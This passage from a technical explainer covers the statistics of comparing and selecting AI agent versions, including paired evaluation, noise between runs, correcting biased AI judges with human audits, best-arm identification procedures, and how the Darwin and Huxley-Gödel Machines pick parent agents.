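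Researchers have therefore turned to more modest goals. In *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, Komiyama, Jang and Honda look for procedures whose worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best possible, and give one, called Almost Tracking, with a guarantee in terms of H. Others ask whether one procedure is at least as good as another on every problem and better on some. Qin asked whether any procedure beats equal division in this sense. According to Goldberger, Wang and others proved in 2024 that none does for two versions with pass/fail scores. For three or more versions with normally distributed scores of equal variance, Imbens and others constructed an elimination procedure in 2025 that beats equal division.

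## Reducing noise and removing bias from the comparison

The minimum of 42,400 evaluations for confirming a one-point gain applies when every evaluation uses a fresh task. A laboratory can often reach the same conclusion with far fewer if each evaluation provides more information about the difference between the versions. It must also ensure that the scoring favors neither version, because extra evaluations can't correct a bias.

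### Running both versions on the same tasks

If the candidate happens to get easier tasks than the incumbent, it looks better than it is. Many of the 42,400 evaluations serve only to average out such differences in task difficulty. ZayxShawn pairs the evaluations, running both versions on every task, to remove these differences.

When both systems are run on the same task, their results are correlated, so the bound of Kaufmann and colleagues, which assumes independent draws, no longer applies. *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen, 2023) studies a model in which the tester picks a set of arms each round and sees one score from each, and scores from the same round may depend on each other. A pair of results on the same task therefore counts as a single observation.

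If C and I are the candidate's and the incumbent's scores on the same task, the variance of their difference is

Var(C − I) = Var(C) + Var(I) − 2 Cov(C, I).

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, as one would expect after a small rewrite.

For pass/fail scores, let b be the share of tasks that only the candidate solves (repairs) and c the share that only the incumbent solves (breakages). The gap Δ is b − c, and the share of tasks on which the two disagree, q, is b + c. On each task, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, C − I, is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is q − Δ², which is nearly q when the gap is small. Two versions that each solve about half the tasks, independently of each other, disagree on about half of them. If they disagree on only 10 percent, the variance is about one fifth as large.

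### The minimum number of pairs

The lower bound follows from the same argument as before, with pairs of scores in place of single scores. Suppose the versions disagree on 10 percent of tasks, with the candidate repairing 5.5 percent and breaking 4.5 percent. The alternative world that is hardest to rule out has the same share of disagreements, but they are split almost evenly, with the incumbent barely ahead. Tasks on which the versions agree don't help distinguish the two worlds. On the rest, the candidate wins 55 percent of the time in the first world and about 50 percent in the second, like the coins in the earlier example.

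The average evidence per pair is therefore q × d(b/q, ½). Since b/q equals ½ + Δ/(2q), this is about Δ²/(2q) when repairs and breakages are nearly balanced, and any procedure that runs both versions on every task needs an average of at least

2q/Δ² × log(1/(2.4δ))

pairs. For a one-point gap and δ at 5 percent, calculating d exactly gives:

| Tasks on which the versions disagree | Repairs | Breakages | Minimum pairs | Minimum evaluations |
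| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (independent results) | 25.5% | 24.5% | 21,200 | 42,400 |
| 30% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 12,700 | 25,400 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4,200 | 8,500 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 810 | 1,620 |
| 1% | 1% | none | 306 | 612 |

Pairing would increase the noise if the versions disagreed on more than half the tasks, but this is unusual. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The unpaired variance is twice that, so pairing typically halves the number of evaluations needed. When the success rate is near 50 percent, a paired variance of p(1 − p) means that the versions disagree on about a quarter of tasks and that confirming a one-point gap takes at least 10,600 pairs.

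*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended analyzing the difference between two systems' scores on each question instead of comparing their overall averages. Some recent methods still don't do this. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, model each configuration's score independently, partly because the optimality theorem behind their method requires it. Their method therefore can't benefit when two configurations fail on the same questions.

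### Why the cost can grow as 1/Δ

In the last row of the table, the candidate repairs some failures and breaks nothing. Each repair is then strong evidence. In the second world half of the disagreements would be breakages, so a repair is twice as probable in the actual world and contributes log 2, or 0.69. About three repairs are enough to reach the required 2.12. A repair turns up once in every 1/Δ tasks, so the minimum is about 3/Δ pairs. (Lemma 1 requires breakages to be possible in both worlds, but the figure of 306 is the limit as their rate approaches zero.)

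If the gap shrinks from one point to a tenth of a point, the minimum for such a candidate rises tenfold, from 306 pairs to about 3,060. If the versions still disagree on 10 percent of tasks, the minimum rises a hundredfold, from 4,200 pairs to about 424,000. This is because repairs and breakages become almost equally common, so each one provides much less evidence.

Saad and colleagues prove a more general version of this for scores between 0 and 1. Their procedure compares two arms at a cost proportional to

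Var(C − I)/Δ² + 1/Δ,

apart from logarithmic factors, and the tester doesn't have to know the variance in advance. When every disagreement is a repair, the variance is about Δ and both terms are about 1/Δ. The cost can't fall much further for pass/fail scores because the versions have to disagree on at least a share Δ of tasks. Normally distributed scores have no such limit. If the candidate's score is always the incumbent's plus a small random amount whose mean and standard deviation are both ε, separate draws require a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε², while paired draws require about the same number however small ε is.

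Practical tests need somewhat more than the minimum. ZayxShawn's betting rule, which stakes half the current wealth, reaches $20 after eight repairs in a row. With one repair per 100 tasks, that takes about 800 tasks, or 1,600 evaluations. This would confirm that the candidate is better overall, but it could still break some tasks. Even after 306 tasks without a breakage, the breakage rate could be almost 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

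### Choice of tasks and run-to-run variation

Pairing doesn't remove the randomness of an agent's individual attempts. Wang splits the variance of a paired difference into two parts. The first, V_task, is how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. The second, V_run, comes from the randomness of the attempts. With N tasks and K runs of each version on each task, the variance of the average difference is

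(V_task + V_run/K)/N.

Repeated runs shrink only the second part.

To see how much this matters, suppose an agent's score on a 500-task benchmark has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The difference between two such scores then has a run-to-run standard error of 2.1 points. Wang found that for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the run-to-run one. Combining the two figures gives:

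| Runs of each version on each task | Total evaluations | Standard error with 500 tasks | Standard error if each evaluation pair used a new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.15 points | 2.15 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.12 points | 1.08 points |
| 36 | 36,000 | 0.50 points | 0.36 points |
| no limit | no limit | 0.35 points | 0 |

For the same number of evaluations, new tasks are always at least as good as repeated runs. But good tasks are scarce, and for closely related versions, repeated runs are nearly as useful until run-to-run variation contributes little to the noise in the comparison. With 500 tasks of this kind, no number of repeated runs would be enough to reliably detect a gain of half a point.

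Averaging helps less when the models are less alike. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50 percent must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Wang calculates that pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 points with many runs per problem.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also affects how much of the noise averaging over repeated runs can remove. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, run-to-run variation was larger than the variation from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't necessarily make a comparison more precise.

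*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a significance test on one run of each system may describe those two runs correctly without showing that the methods differ. The warning is right when a whole run shares one random event, such as the seed used to train a model, because five hundred tasks then provide only one sample of that event. It is too pessimistic if each task gets its own independent attempt, because the differences between tasks then already include the run-to-run noise.

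### How much agents vary

The measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues also show how often an agent's result on the same task changes between attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks therefore implies that two identical agents get different results on about 22 percent of tasks. The lowest standard deviation in the experiment, 0.7 points, implies about 5 percent, and the highest, 1.8 points, implies about 32 percent.

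A typical candidate's results in these experiments would therefore differ from its incumbent's on about 22 percent of tasks even if the rewrite had no effect. With one run per task, confirming a one-point gain then takes at least about 9,500 pairs, rather than 306, even if the candidate's underlying chance of success is no lower on any task.

One agent built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent all five times, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not others. Setting the temperature to zero mostly delays the point where repeated runs diverge. In a simpler agent program around the same model, this setting moved the median position of the first differing token from 5 to 56.

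More recent benchmarks show similar instability. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents on a quality index from 0 to 100, reports that the mid-range model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.28 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of 32 test points, 15 passed in every run, one failed in every run, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

*EvoWeb* (2026) reports the standard deviation of each model's grade over three runs on 32 web applications. It was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so three runs can't show whether the 0.001 gap between Sonnet and Opus is real. By the formula for normally distributed scores, confirming a gap that small would take at least 10,600 runs of the entire benchmark. The standard deviations also don't include the variation that would come from choosing different applications.

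Averaging the variance of the attempts on each task over all tasks gives a better estimate of run-to-run noise than three or five overall scores, which estimate it poorly. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based only on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

### Finer scores and better-chosen tasks

Wang points out that a pass/fail benchmark returns only one bit of information after an agent has done a lot of work. A finer score, such as the share of unit tests passed, can be more informative. If it lowered the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3 and left the gap at 0.01, testers would need 36 percent as many evaluations.

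But a finer score may also shrink the gap between versions. In AgentLens, the pass rate would vary by about 6 points from run to run if each of the 16 unstable points passed half the time. The quality index varies by less than one point, partly because one extra pass moves it much less than it moves the pass rate. Even so, 60.5 percent of the index's variance came from the pass/fail verification. A finer score may also change which version ranks higher, since a candidate can pass more unit tests on average while completing fewer tasks.

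*Identical Runs, Different Results* scores the finished product on a continuous scale and runs each agent setup 52 times on a single task. This measures run-to-run variation closely, but a version that is better on one task may be worse on others.

Testing only the tasks where behavior has changed can save more evaluations. Suppose a rewrite affects one task in ten and raises the success rate on those tasks by 10 points, for an overall gain of one point. If identical agents disagree on 22 percent of tasks, testing on all tasks takes at least 9,500 pairs, because the unaffected nine tenths add noise but no signal. Testing only on the affected tasks takes at least 95 pairs, if those tasks are about as noisy as the full set. This works only if the tester can identify the affected tasks, for instance by checking whether a task triggers the rewritten code, and is confident that the rewrite doesn't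 harm the rest.

Choosing tasks based on the incumbent's results biases the comparison. Testing the candidate only on tasks that the incumbent has just failed favors the candidate, because some of those failures were bad luck. The agent that averages 34.4 percent would solve about 17 percent of its own failed tasks on a second attempt, so a modification with no effect would seem to have fixed those tasks.

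When scoring is the expensive step, testers can save money by running every version on every task and scoring only tasks where the outputs differ. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, tried this with four systems that classify bank customers' requests. All four gave the same answer to 338 of 385 requests, so the correct labels for those requests could not affect the comparison. By sampling labels only from the other 47, they needed an average of 28 labels instead of 222 to find a system within one percentage point of the best. The total cost, including running the systems, fell by 82 percent.

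### When the scores are biased

These methods all reduce random error, but they don't correct scoring that favors one version. Suppose the candidate is one point worse but an AI judge overrates it by two points, perhaps because the judge gives longer answers higher scores and the rewrite made the answers longer. With more tasks, the measured difference approaches a one-point lead for the candidate. If success rates are near 50 percent, a tester who evaluates each version on 500 separate tasks and picks the higher score would choose wrongly 62 percent of the time. With 50,000 tasks per version, that rises to 99.9 percent.

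A bias that affects both versions equally cancels out of the difference between their scores. If testers know that any remaining bias is at most two points, they can still confirm a candidate whose measured lead is reliably above two points. A true one-point gain can pass this test only if the judge overrates the candidate by more than one point.

Ao and colleagues prove that judge scores alone can be useless when the size of the bias is unknown. In their example, the judge gives each of two systems a score of 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Human reviewers would replace these scores with 0.2 and 1.0 for the first system, for an average of 0.6, and with 0 and 0.8 for the second, for an average of 0.4. If the two systems are swapped, the better system changes but the distribution of the judge's scores stays the same. The KL divergence between the two cases is therefore zero, so no number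 of judge scores adds any evidence, and every procedure that relies on them alone is wrong at least half the time in one of the cases.

### Correcting a judge with human audits

Human reviewers can score a sample of the results to measure the judge's bias, but simply averaging their scores can introduce a new bias. If people review 90 percent of the results that the judge scored 0 for the first system in the example, and 10 percent of those it scored 1, the average human score is 0.28, while the system's true average is 0.6. Reviewing more results in the same proportions would not remove this bias.

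Ao and colleagues correct for the selection by giving each reviewed result a weight. If F is the judge's score, Y the human score and π the probability of review, a reviewed result counts as

F + (Y − F)/π,

and an unreviewed one counts as F. Suppose the judge gives 0.9, a human would give 0.6, and the chance of review is 20 percent. The result then counts as 0.9 four times out of five and as 0.9 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.6 once in five, which averages 0.6, the human score. The correction works for any judge, provided that the system records each review probability, picks the reviews at random with those probabilities, and never sets one to zero. A bias in cases that nobody reviews would stay hidden.

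The correction is valid even with a poor judge, but a better judge reduces the number of human labels it needs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with judges that were biased, shared most of their errors, or all failed on the same 8 percent of cases. The method's error guarantee held each time, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that, on a limited budget, a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than human review alone, depending on how accurate the judge is.

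The correction adds noise because the occasional large weights make the scores more variable. With a constant review probability π, the variance of a corrected score is

Var(Y) + (1 − π)/π × E[(Y − F)²].

Suppose scores are pass/fail, success rates are near 50 percent, and people review one in ten of the judge's results. If the judge disagrees with human reviewers on 2 percent of results, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.43, and a test of a one-point gap needs at least about 73,000 runs and 7,300 reviews, compared with 42,400 of each if people review every result. If the judge disagrees on 10 percent, the test needs about 195,000 runs and 19,500 reviews.

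Whether auditing only some results saves money depends on the price of a run. Ao and colleagues use $0.01 per judge score and $0.20 per human review as typical prices for customer-service text. For a coding agent that costs $0.35 per run, auditing one result in ten with the more accurate judge is cheaper than reviewing everything only if a review costs more than about $0.33, and a careful review of a code change probably costs far more.

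Testers can lower the cost by reviewing more often where the judge is least reliable. In simulations by Ao and colleagues, this cut total cost by 48 to 50 percent compared with reviewing at a constant rate. In a support-ticket experiment, their procedure picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by about 90 percent.

Running both versions on the same case can also save reviews when one human label, such as the correct category of a request, is enough to score both outputs. It doesn't save reviews when a reviewer has to judge each output separately. In a simulation of three systems with correlated results, Ao and colleagues found that sharing cases and labels reduced the average cost of finding the best system from 5,176 to 2,287 units. When the results were independent, the cost fell only from 5,145 to 4,585.

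Guarantees that hold for any judge require many evaluations. In another simulation with four systems, one of their procedures met its error guarantee in all 1,000 trials but never reached a decision within 2,000 rounds. Its confidence intervals allow for the largest weight that a single review could receive, so they are much wider than the typical error.

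## Choosing among many candidate successors

A system that generates its own rewrites will often have several candidates at once and need to find the best. Suppose that nine of its ten versions, including the incumbent, solve 50 percent of tasks and the tenth solves 55 percent. With δ at 5 percent, telling two versions apart at this gap takes at least about 1,700 evaluations. Finding the better version among all ten takes at least about 6,800, even if the tester divides the evaluations well.

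### Moving one version at a time

Theorem 4 of Kaufmann and colleagues gives a lower bound for any number of versions. It applies Lemma 1 once for each version, using a second world in which only that version changes. A worse version rises until it is just ahead of the best one, or the best version falls until it is just behind the runner-up. Either change makes the original answer wrong, so the tester needs enough scores from the version that moved to rule the change out. Each of these requirements concerns a different version's evaluations, so they add up to

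E[total] ≥ (1/KL(best, runner-up) + Σ 1/KL(a, best)) × log(1/(2.4δ)),

where the sum runs over every version a except the best.

In the example, each KL divergence is about 0.005, so each of the ten versions needs at least 424 evaluations and the total is at least 4,240. The theorem also applies to finding the m best versions, which would suit a system that keeps several parents.

As with two versions, moving one at a time gives a bound that is too low.

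### A game between the tester and an opponent

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, combined all the second worlds in one formula. Let w be a list of shares that add up to 1, with wₐ the share of evaluations that version a receives. The minimum average total is T\* × log(1/(2.4δ)), where

1/T\* = max over w of [ min over second worlds of Σ wₐ × KLₐ ].

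One can read this as a game. The tester first chooses how to divide the evaluations. An opponent sees that choice and picks a second world, with a different best version, that the tester's scores will be slowest to rule out. The sum is the average evidence per evaluation against that world. The tester wants the division that maximizes this evidence given the opponent's best reply.

In the example, the tester gives a share w₁ to the leader and a share w to each of the other nine. The opponent picks one of the nine and moves it and the leader to a common success rate, with the leader barely behind. The version with fewer evaluations moves further, since there are fewer scores to contradict the move. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², the average evidence per evaluation is then

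Δ²/(2σ²) × 1/(1/w₁ + 1/w).

The tester does best by giving a quarter of the evaluations to the leader (w₁ = 1/4) and a twelfth to each of the others (w = 1/12), so 1/w₁ + 1/w = 4 + 12 = 16. The opponent's best reply is to lower the leader from 55 to 53.75 percent and raise one rival from 50 to 53.75 percent.

With K versions, the leader's best share is 1/(1 + √(K − 1)), and the minimum is

2σ²/Δ² × (1 + √(K − 1))² × log(1/(2.4δ)).

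Near a success rate of 50 percent, σ² is 0.25. For one version that is 5 points better than all the others, this gives:

| Versions | Theorem 4 | Exact formula | Minimum with equal division | Leader's best share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 850 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 50% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 3,800 | 4,200 | 33% |
| 10 | 4,200 | 6,800 | 8,500 | 25% |
| 50 | 21,200 | 27,100 | 42,400 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 42,400 | 50,800 | 84,800 | 9% |

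Nine separate two-version tests would need at least 15,300 evaluations. A joint test needs fewer than half as many because every evaluation of the leader counts in all nine comparisons.

Versions that are clearly worse add relatively few evaluations. In the earlier example with success rates of 55, 53, 50, 50 and 45 percent, the minimum is about 11,600 evaluations, and the best plan uses 91 percent of them on the top two versions. Testing only those two would take 10,600. The number of candidates therefore matters much less than how many of them are close to the best.

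The second-best candidate can need more evaluations than the best one. For success rates of 50, 10 and 2 percent, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate that the optimal shares of evaluations are about 39, 42 and 19 percent.

### Track-and-Stop

A real tester doesn't know which version leads or by how much, so the best shares are unknown too. Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, estimates them as it goes:

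1. Evaluate every version once.
2. Treat the current average scores as if they were the true means, and calculate the best shares for them.
3. If any version has had very few evaluations (fewer than roughly the square root of the total so far), evaluate that one next.
4. Otherwise, evaluate the version that is furthest behind its target.
5. Stop if the evidence for the current leader is strong enough. If not, return to step 2.

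Without step 3, a good version that fails its first few tasks might get a tiny share and never recover. In step 4, the tester can aim at the latest shares or at the running sum of all the shares calculated so far, as in *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021). The running sum changes less when one estimate is off.

Step 5 compares the leader with each rival. For normally distributed scores, if the two have had N₁ and N₂ evaluations, the evidence that the leader is truly ahead is

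N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂) × (difference in average scores)²/(2σ²).

The procedure stops when the smallest of these values passes a boundary that accounts for repeated checking. Suppose the tester uses the conjectured boundary from the two-version simulations and splits the 5 percent error limit among the nine rivals. If the measured scores match the true ones, the test in the example ends after about 24,000 evaluations, three and a half times the minimum.

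The ratio approaches 1 as δ shrinks to zero, whatever the true means are. Qin sought a fixed-budget counterpart to this result.

This result requires a single best version, but two rewrites can easily tie for first. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts Track-and-Stop to handle ties when the tester knows how many versions share the top score. A self-improving system will seldom know this number. According to the same paper, an earlier variant by Degenne and Koolen, "sticky" Track-and-Stop, works without it.

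### Why the winner's score is too high

The version with the highest score probably ranked first partly through luck, so its score tends to overstate its true success rate, even if each version's score is unbiased.

Suppose ten equally good versions each attempt 500 fresh tasks, and each solves half of them on average. A single score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but the highest of the ten scores averages 3.4 points above the true rate. With 100 versions, the highest score averages 5.6 points above it. A system that adopted the winner and reported its score would appear to have made a useful improvement when it had made none.

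The bias is smaller when one version is really better. If one version solves 55 percent and nine solve 50, the better version finishes first about 74 percent of the time, and the winner's score is on average 1.7 points too high. Track-and-Stop limits the chance of naming the wrong version, but it doesn't remove this bias, because it tends to stop when the leader has been doing unusually well.

A tester can get an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance by running it again on fresh tasks and ignoring the scores that selected it. The incumbent needs fresh scores as well. If it was selected the same way, its recorded score is probably too high, and a slightly better candidate may look worse.

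### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

People who choose among existing language models often have hundreds of options. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, May 2026) introduced PULSE, a procedure for finding the model that would score highest on a fixed benchmark. PULSE builds on UCB-E, a fixed-budget procedure that adds a bonus to each model's average score and tests the model with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a model answers more questions, so UCB-E concentrates on models that score well or have had little testing.

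PULSE also estimates the chance that a model will correctly answer a question it hasn't answered yet. It describes each model and each question by a list of 100 numbers and combines the two lists to make the estimate. It learns the questions' numbers from older models' results and adjusts each new model's numbers as its answers come in.

These predictions may be biased toward one model. PULSE corrects for this using real scores on randomly chosen questions, much as Ao and colleagues correct an AI judge using human reviews. If the predictions correlate at 0.6 with the real scores, each new result can add 36 percent less variance.

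Tolochinsky and colleagues simulated the selection using published results. They built pools of 1,000 models in which the best was about 1, 2 or 3 points ahead of the second, and repeated each test 500 times. The total budget was about 540,000 model calls, less than 5 percent of the 12 million needed to run 1,000 models on the 12,000 questions of one benchmark. To find the best model 95 percent of the time, PULSE needed up to 46 percent fewer calls than UCB-E. A version without the correction, which treated predictions as real scores, did worse than UCB-E throughout.

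These experiments are the main evidence for PULSE. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of finding the best model, but at the exploration setting used in the experiments, that bound is below zero and so guarantees nothing. The method also needs older models' scores on the same questions. A self-improving system could use scores from its earlier versions, but it would have few of them at the start. Because the benchmark is fixed, the model it selects may not be the best on new questions.

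### Choosing which answers to label

Select-LLM, the method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025), reduces the number of questions a person must label with a correct answer. It still runs every model on every question first, then chooses which questions to label.

The method starts by giving each model an equal probability of being the best. It then selects the question on which the models most likely to be best disagree most, because labeling it will best distinguish them. Once the question is labeled, the method raises the probability of models whose answers were close to the label, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats.

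Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this on stored outputs from 156 models, covering 23 combinations of task and scoring method. They compared Select-LLM with five other ways of choosing questions, including random choice. Select-LLM needed between 14.9 and 81.8 percent fewer labels than the strongest alternative to identify the best model in all 1,000 repetitions. The smallest reduction was on Russian–English translation and the largest on news summaries.

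Select-LLM has no stopping rule and no proven error guarantee, so a user can't tell when it has seen enough labels. Stopping early can lead to a poor choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with enough labels for Select-LLM to pick the best model 70 percent of the time, the worst 5 percent of repetitions picked a model whose score was at least 14 percent below the best in relative terms. Random choice with the same number of labels kept that loss to 2.4 percent. Select-LLM did, however, have the smallest loss in 64 of the 92 comparisons of this kind.

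For a coding agent that automatic tests can grade, labels cost almost nothing and running the agent is the main expense. Select-LLM would then save little, while PULSE might save a lot. The reverse holds when a person has to write a correct answer for each task.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests can resolve

Choosing the best candidate is harder in self-improving searches than in these model pools because the searches create new candidates as they go and can evaluate each one only a few times. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as representative of this approach and the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a later development of it.

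The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in three stages, which bring an agent's total to 10, 60 and then 200 SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how well a tester can tell two agents apart at each total by simply picking the one with the higher score. It assumes success rates near 50 percent. The last two columns also assume that both agents attempt the same tasks and get different results on a quarter of them.

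| Tasks per agent | Gap that gives a 5% error, different tasks | Gap that gives a 5% error, same tasks | Chance of picking the worse agent when the gap is 5 points, same tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 37 points | 26 points | 38% |
| 60 | 15 points | 11 points | 22% |
| 200 | 8 points | 6 points | 8% |

The first stage can therefore find broken agents but can't rank working ones, which fits its purpose of checking that an agent can still edit code. The second stage is also imprecise. An agent with a true success rate of 45 percent falls short of the 40 percent needed for further testing about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 35 percent reaches it about 17 percent of the time. Even with 200 tasks, the system can't reliably detect a gain of one or two percentage points from a single rewrite.

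The search can tolerate noisy scores because every working agent stays in the archive. Zhang and colleagues choose parents at random, and an agent's chance of being chosen rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 55 percent instead of 50 percent by luck therefore becomes a parent only slightly more often.

The rise in the best score from 20 to 50 percent is also far too large to be luck. If all 80 new agents had been equally good and each had attempted 200 tasks, the best score would have exceeded their true success rate by about 9 points on average. The run is therefore good evidence that the search as a whole produced a better agent, even though most of the individual comparisons were too noisy to be conclusive.

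### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that agents which score well on coding tasks will also be good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a high-scoring agent may have disappointing descendants while a weaker one starts a successful line. Their system therefore judges a potential parent by the pooled success rate of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants.

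For example, suppose two agents have each attempted 20 tasks, and their descendants have attempted 80:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Descendants' successes | 30 of 80 (38%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Clade's successes | 42 of 100 (42%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

Agent A's own score is 15 points higher than Agent B's, but that lead is less than one standard error. Agent B's clade scores 11 points higher than Agent A's, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually pick B as the next parent.

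The system chooses by Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the agent's results, using a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. It then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be picked. Early in the run, B would beat A in about 94 percent of draws. Later, the system multiplies both parameters by a growing factor, which makes the draws less random as the budget runs out.

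The system decides which agent to test next with a separate draw based only on each agent's own results. In this draw, A would beat B about 83 percent of the time. Each test is a single task, so the system can quickly drop an agent that keeps failing. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests a new agent on a whole batch of tasks before testing any other agent.

Under a third rule, the system creates another agent whenever the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 evaluations it will have about 55 agents with an average of about 15 evaluations each, and after 8,000 it will have about 220 with an average of 36.

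Standard best-arm bounds don't fully describe such a search because they assume all the candidates exist from the start. Wang and colleagues also note that models with an endless supply of arms usually treat each new arm as an independent draw, whereas a rewritten agent resembles its parent.

### Results and computing time

Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another self-improving coding agent, which always modifies its best version so far. All three started from the same agent and had up to 800 evaluations. One experiment used 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the other used Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages.

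| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 42 percent as many CPU-hours as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 15 percent as many on Polyglot. These figures count the hours that processors were reserved. Some of the saving comes from scheduling, because each processor starts a new job as soon as it finishes the last one.

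The differences in score are much weaker evidence. On SWE-bench, scores of 56.7 percent and 53.3 percent correspond to 34 and 32 solved tasks. Confirming a gap of that size between two agents would take at least 3,800 evaluations on fresh tasks. Showing that one search method tends to produce better agents than another would take many complete runs of each.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether clade scores predict success. They compared each agent's predicted potential with the highest score among its descendants, leaving out the branch that contained the top-scoring descendant so that the prediction didn't use the answer. When predictions based on more evaluations were given more weight, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.78 for clade scores, 0.44 for SICA's scores and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. Removing the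 weighting therefore made the advantage of clade scores much smaller on SWE-bench, although it made the advantage larger on Polyglot. Each correlation also comes from a different system's search, and the highest score in a large family is more likely to be due to luck.

### What pooling gains and what it assumes

Pooling gives the system far more data about each potential parent. The success rate of one agent, estimated from 15 evaluations, has a standard error of 13 points when the rate is near 50 percent. If the agent has ten children with 15 evaluations each, their combined success rate has a standard error of about 4 points.

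That figure applies only if all the children are equally good. If their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, ten children are only ten samples of what the parent can produce, and the standard error of their average is about 5 points. With 100 evaluations per child, it is 3.5 points, but a calculation that assumes equally good children gives 1.6. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's beta distributions ignore this variation, so they become too narrow as evaluations accumulate.

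Pooling also assumes that a line's average predicts well how good its best eventual agent will be. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the expected score of that best future agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under several assumptions, including that proofs use no resources and every modification uses the same amount. The clade's past success rate only estimates that score. An agent with one excellent child and nine poor ones could have a low average. The actual system partly corrects for this by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

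Running many tests at once caused another problem. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so a new agent's early results come mostly from easy tasks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that many agents succeeded on their first ten tasks and that their success rates then dropped quickly. This bias had almost disappeared after more than 50 evaluations, but most agents in an 800-evaluation run get far fewer. They put the total cost of the experiments, for all three systems, at about $5,000.

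A clade's score can't show that any particular member is better than the incumbent. For the final choice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses each agent's own results and picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate, a low percentile of the beta distribution. At the 1st percentile, an agent that solved 120 of 200 tasks ranks above one that solved 8 of 10. This reduces the risk of choosing an agent that was lucky on a few tasks, although the winner's score can still be too high.

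In their largest experiment, Wang and colleagues ran 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. They then tested the starting agent and the chosen agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search. The starting agent solved 72 and the chosen agent 83, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 8.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Some shrinkage is expected after picking a winner, but the new tasks were also different and the sample was small. If the two agents disagreed on about a quarter of these tasks, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors. This favors the chosen agent but does not confirm that it is better.

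## Confirming a long sequence of modifications

A self-improving system chooses between an incumbent and a candidate many times. Each successor proposes the next candidates, so the evaluations and errors from all the tests add up.

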